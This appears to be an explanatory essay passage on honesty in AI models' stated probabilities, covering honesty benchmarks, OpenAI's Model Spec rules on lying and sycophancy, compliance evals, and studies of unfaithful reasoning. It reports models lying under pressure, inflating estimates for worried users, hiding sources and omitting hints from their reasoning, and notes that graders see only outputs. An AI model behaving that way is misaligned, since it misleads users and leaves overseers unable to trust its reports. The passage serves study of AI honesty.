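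Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on the benchmark's roughly 1,500 examples. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Grok 2 lied in about 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, since many of the remaining answers were evasive. All of these models are well out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but the result does show that accuracy and honesty can vary independently.

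The method assumes that a model believes what it says in a neutral conversation. This is a reasonable assumption when the question is whether a famous fraud took place. It is less safe for a forecast, because a model might give the experts' 70% in the neutral conversation too. Researchers would need to test the model with a bet or some other decision to find out whether that 70% was its own credence.

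They would also have to allow for noise, which makes a shift from 60% to 70% harder to interpret than a contradiction such as "yes" in private and "no" under pressure. The model may just have reasoned differently the second time, as the models in Smolin and Wilder's study often did. To show that a model inflates its estimate for a worried shareholder, researchers would have to ask it many times with and without the worry and compare the averages.

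Catching a single lie is harder. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested three lie-detection methods on 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. All three systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal whether the model had lied. If a model says "I think 70%", the transcript usually doesn't reveal whether it's lying, because nothing in the conversation shows whether it thought something else.

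### OpenAI's "Do not lie" rule

The rule "Do not lie" in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec covers two kinds of lie. By default, the assistant shouldn't lie by commission, which means saying something it knows to be untrue, or by omission, which means "deliberately withholding information" that would make an important difference to how the user understands the facts. OpenAI also wants it to volunteer what it knows, how sure it is, and what it can do or has done, above all when the answer could surprise a reasonable user or matter to them.

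An assistant that tells the nervous shareholder "I'd say 70%" when its credence is 50% is lying by commission. OpenAI rules out even white lies. In its example, a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The bad answer begins "I'm sure she'll forgive you", which amounts to a probability near 100%, given to calm him down. In the good answer, the assistant says it can't predict what she will do and offers other help, so an assistant can be honest without giving a number.

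If the assistant deliberately doesn't mention that it disagrees with the analysts, it is lying by omission. The trial result and the assistant's 50% estimate would change both the user's view of the drug and her decision. If she were willing to buy at any probability above 40%, her decision would stay the same, but the omission would probably still break the rule, which is about her understanding.

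Giving a market price as "I think 70%" is a less obvious case. The statement is true if the assistant has adopted the price as its credence, and many users wouldn't care where the number came from. But the assistant lies if it tells the user that it worked the number out separately. Even if the user doesn't ask, she might reasonably be surprised to learn that "I think" meant "I looked up the market", and the assistant is supposed to volunteer such information.

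Switching meanings breaks the rule when the assistant knowingly misdescribes its earlier statement. It may also break OpenAI's separate rule against sycophancy, under which the assistant shouldn't change its stance solely to agree with the user. An assistant that denies its 70% was its own credence as soon as someone objects is avoiding an argument, much as a sycophantic assistant would. But it hasn't strictly changed its stance, because it never says what it now believes.

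The word "deliberately" excludes cases where a model might switch unintentionally from its own estimate to the analysts' because its training mixed the two. The user would be just as badly informed, but it would be a stretch to call this lying. *Truthful AI*'s negligence standard fits better, since a developer could have trained the model to keep the two estimates separate.

Like OpenAI's objectivity rule, this one is a default that developers and users can explicitly override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. When a user asks, Fred is supposed to say that it isn't sure. By the same logic, a brokerage could instruct its assistant to present the firm's 70% as the assistant's own opinion, and an assistant that complied would be following the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that using a model to mislead people may violate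 its usage policies, so the responsibility would lie with the brokerage. A vaguer instruction, such as "sound confident", presumably wouldn't be explicit enough to permit a false estimate.

Made-up numbers are fine when readers don't expect them to be true. OpenAI allows its assistant to invent official statistics for a satirical article, and an invented 70% in a novel would be just as harmless.

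An assistant that reports the analysts' 70% but hides its own 50% is no less at fault than one that falsely says "I'd say 70%", because the user buys the same shares either way. When the assistant has to protect confidential information, OpenAI prefers a lie of omission to a lie of commission, and a refusal to both. But this user's question involves no secret, so the assistant can just give her a good answer.

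Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear and can take a side when asked. The first rule would cover the inflated estimate for the nervous shareholder. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### What a compliance score can miss

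*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that OpenAI used to measure how well its models follow 225 separate requirements in the Model Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each response five times from 1 to 7, using the conversation, the Model Spec and a short note on what counts as compliance. A response passes if its median score is at least 6.

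GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe report improvement on honesty and transparency as well as overall. Some of the rise is expected because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn that the test set is small for such a broad document and uses simple everyday requests instead of attempts to trick the model.

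The larger difficulty for stated probabilities is that the grader sees only what the model wrote. If a model says "I think 70%" about the drug, the grader can check that it hedged and didn't flatter the user, but not whether its credence was 50%. The grader could notice a false source if the conversation includes the market page that the model opened, and could catch a switch of meaning by comparing two of the model's replies. So this kind of test could detect some of the faults, but it would miss a number that the model doesn't believe unless researchers also measured the belief.

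### Reporting a number without believing it

Someone who clearly reports a consensus isn't lying about their own belief. A newsreader who says "forecasters give rain a 70% chance" can expect a dry day and still be honest. An assistant that says "analysts average 70%" likewise makes a true claim about analysts. Honesty can't require speakers to add a personal view to every quotation, because that would make libraries and encyclopedias dishonest.

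A defender of consensus could also argue that if a developer announced that the assistant's probabilities always mean the expert average, "there is a 70% chance" would be short for "the analysts' average estimate is 70%". The assistant could then think the analysts were wrong without contradicting what it said.

This argument holds for the sentence itself, but less well for the conversation around it. Few users would read the announcement, and the research on wording gives no reason to expect they would guess the convention. Even a user who knew it could ask whether she should know anything else before buying, and an assistant that had read the trial result would mislead her by saying no. Newsreaders rarely have to answer that question, but assistants often do. The convention also couldn't cover "I think 70%", because the ordinary meaning of that phrase is too well established.

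Another objection is that a model without credences can't misreport them. This is fair, since the evidence that models have credences is inconclusive. If they have none, the assistant that tells the nervous shareholder "I'd say 70%" isn't concealing a credence of 50%, so it isn't lying in the usual sense.

But the objection doesn't help the assistant much. If a model has no credences, "I think 70%" suggests a state of mind that doesn't exist, so the phrase could mislead in every conversation. We can also describe most of the damage without mentioning belief. Someone with a record of the conversation and the searches could often check whether the assistant consulted anything besides the market, whether the trial result was among the pages it read, and whether it described the same 70% in two incompatible ways.

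The inflated estimate can be described without attributing beliefs to the model, but this is harder. If the same model gives neutral users 50% and worried users 70% on identical evidence, its estimate depends on something unrelated to the drug. For strong recent models, whose stated probabilities predict most of their decisions, it also seems natural to call the 50% a belief.

### Keeping one meaning and naming the source

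If we can't be sure what a model believes, honesty about probabilities could start with requirements that people can check, such as using phrases consistently. An assistant that says "I'd say" should mean the same thing by it on medicine as on elections, and shouldn't change that meaning after an objection or once the outcome is known. A tester could ask for a probability in many conversations, challenge it in half of them, and then ask in all of them whether the number was the assistant's own estimate or the experts'. The answer shouldn't depend on whether the tester challenged the number.

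Another is a true account of where the number came from. The account can leave out pages the assistant read that don't matter to the user, but it should include any source that supplied the number outright and any evidence that made the assistant depart from that number. Adding "I took that from the market" would have kept the user from counting one price as two estimates.

Models can't yet be relied on to do this unprompted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. In cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are old, and the test was about their reasoning, not their replies to users. But a market price in a prompt works much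 like a hint, and a model that uses one without mentioning it would produce the false "I think".

When an assistant explains what a probability is based on, developers can sometimes check the explanation against a log of the pages it opened. If it says it compared the market with this week's news, but the log shows only the market page, the explanation is false. A log is less useful when the assistant relies on what it learned in training, because the log has no entry for that. The honest explanation may then be short and unimpressive, such as "that's my rough impression, and I can't say exactly what it's based on."

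The assistant that tried to disown its 70% could then have answered the objection about the failed trial honestly by saying, "I said 'I'd say 70%', but I took that figure from analysts and hadn't checked it. Given that trial result, my own estimate is 50%."
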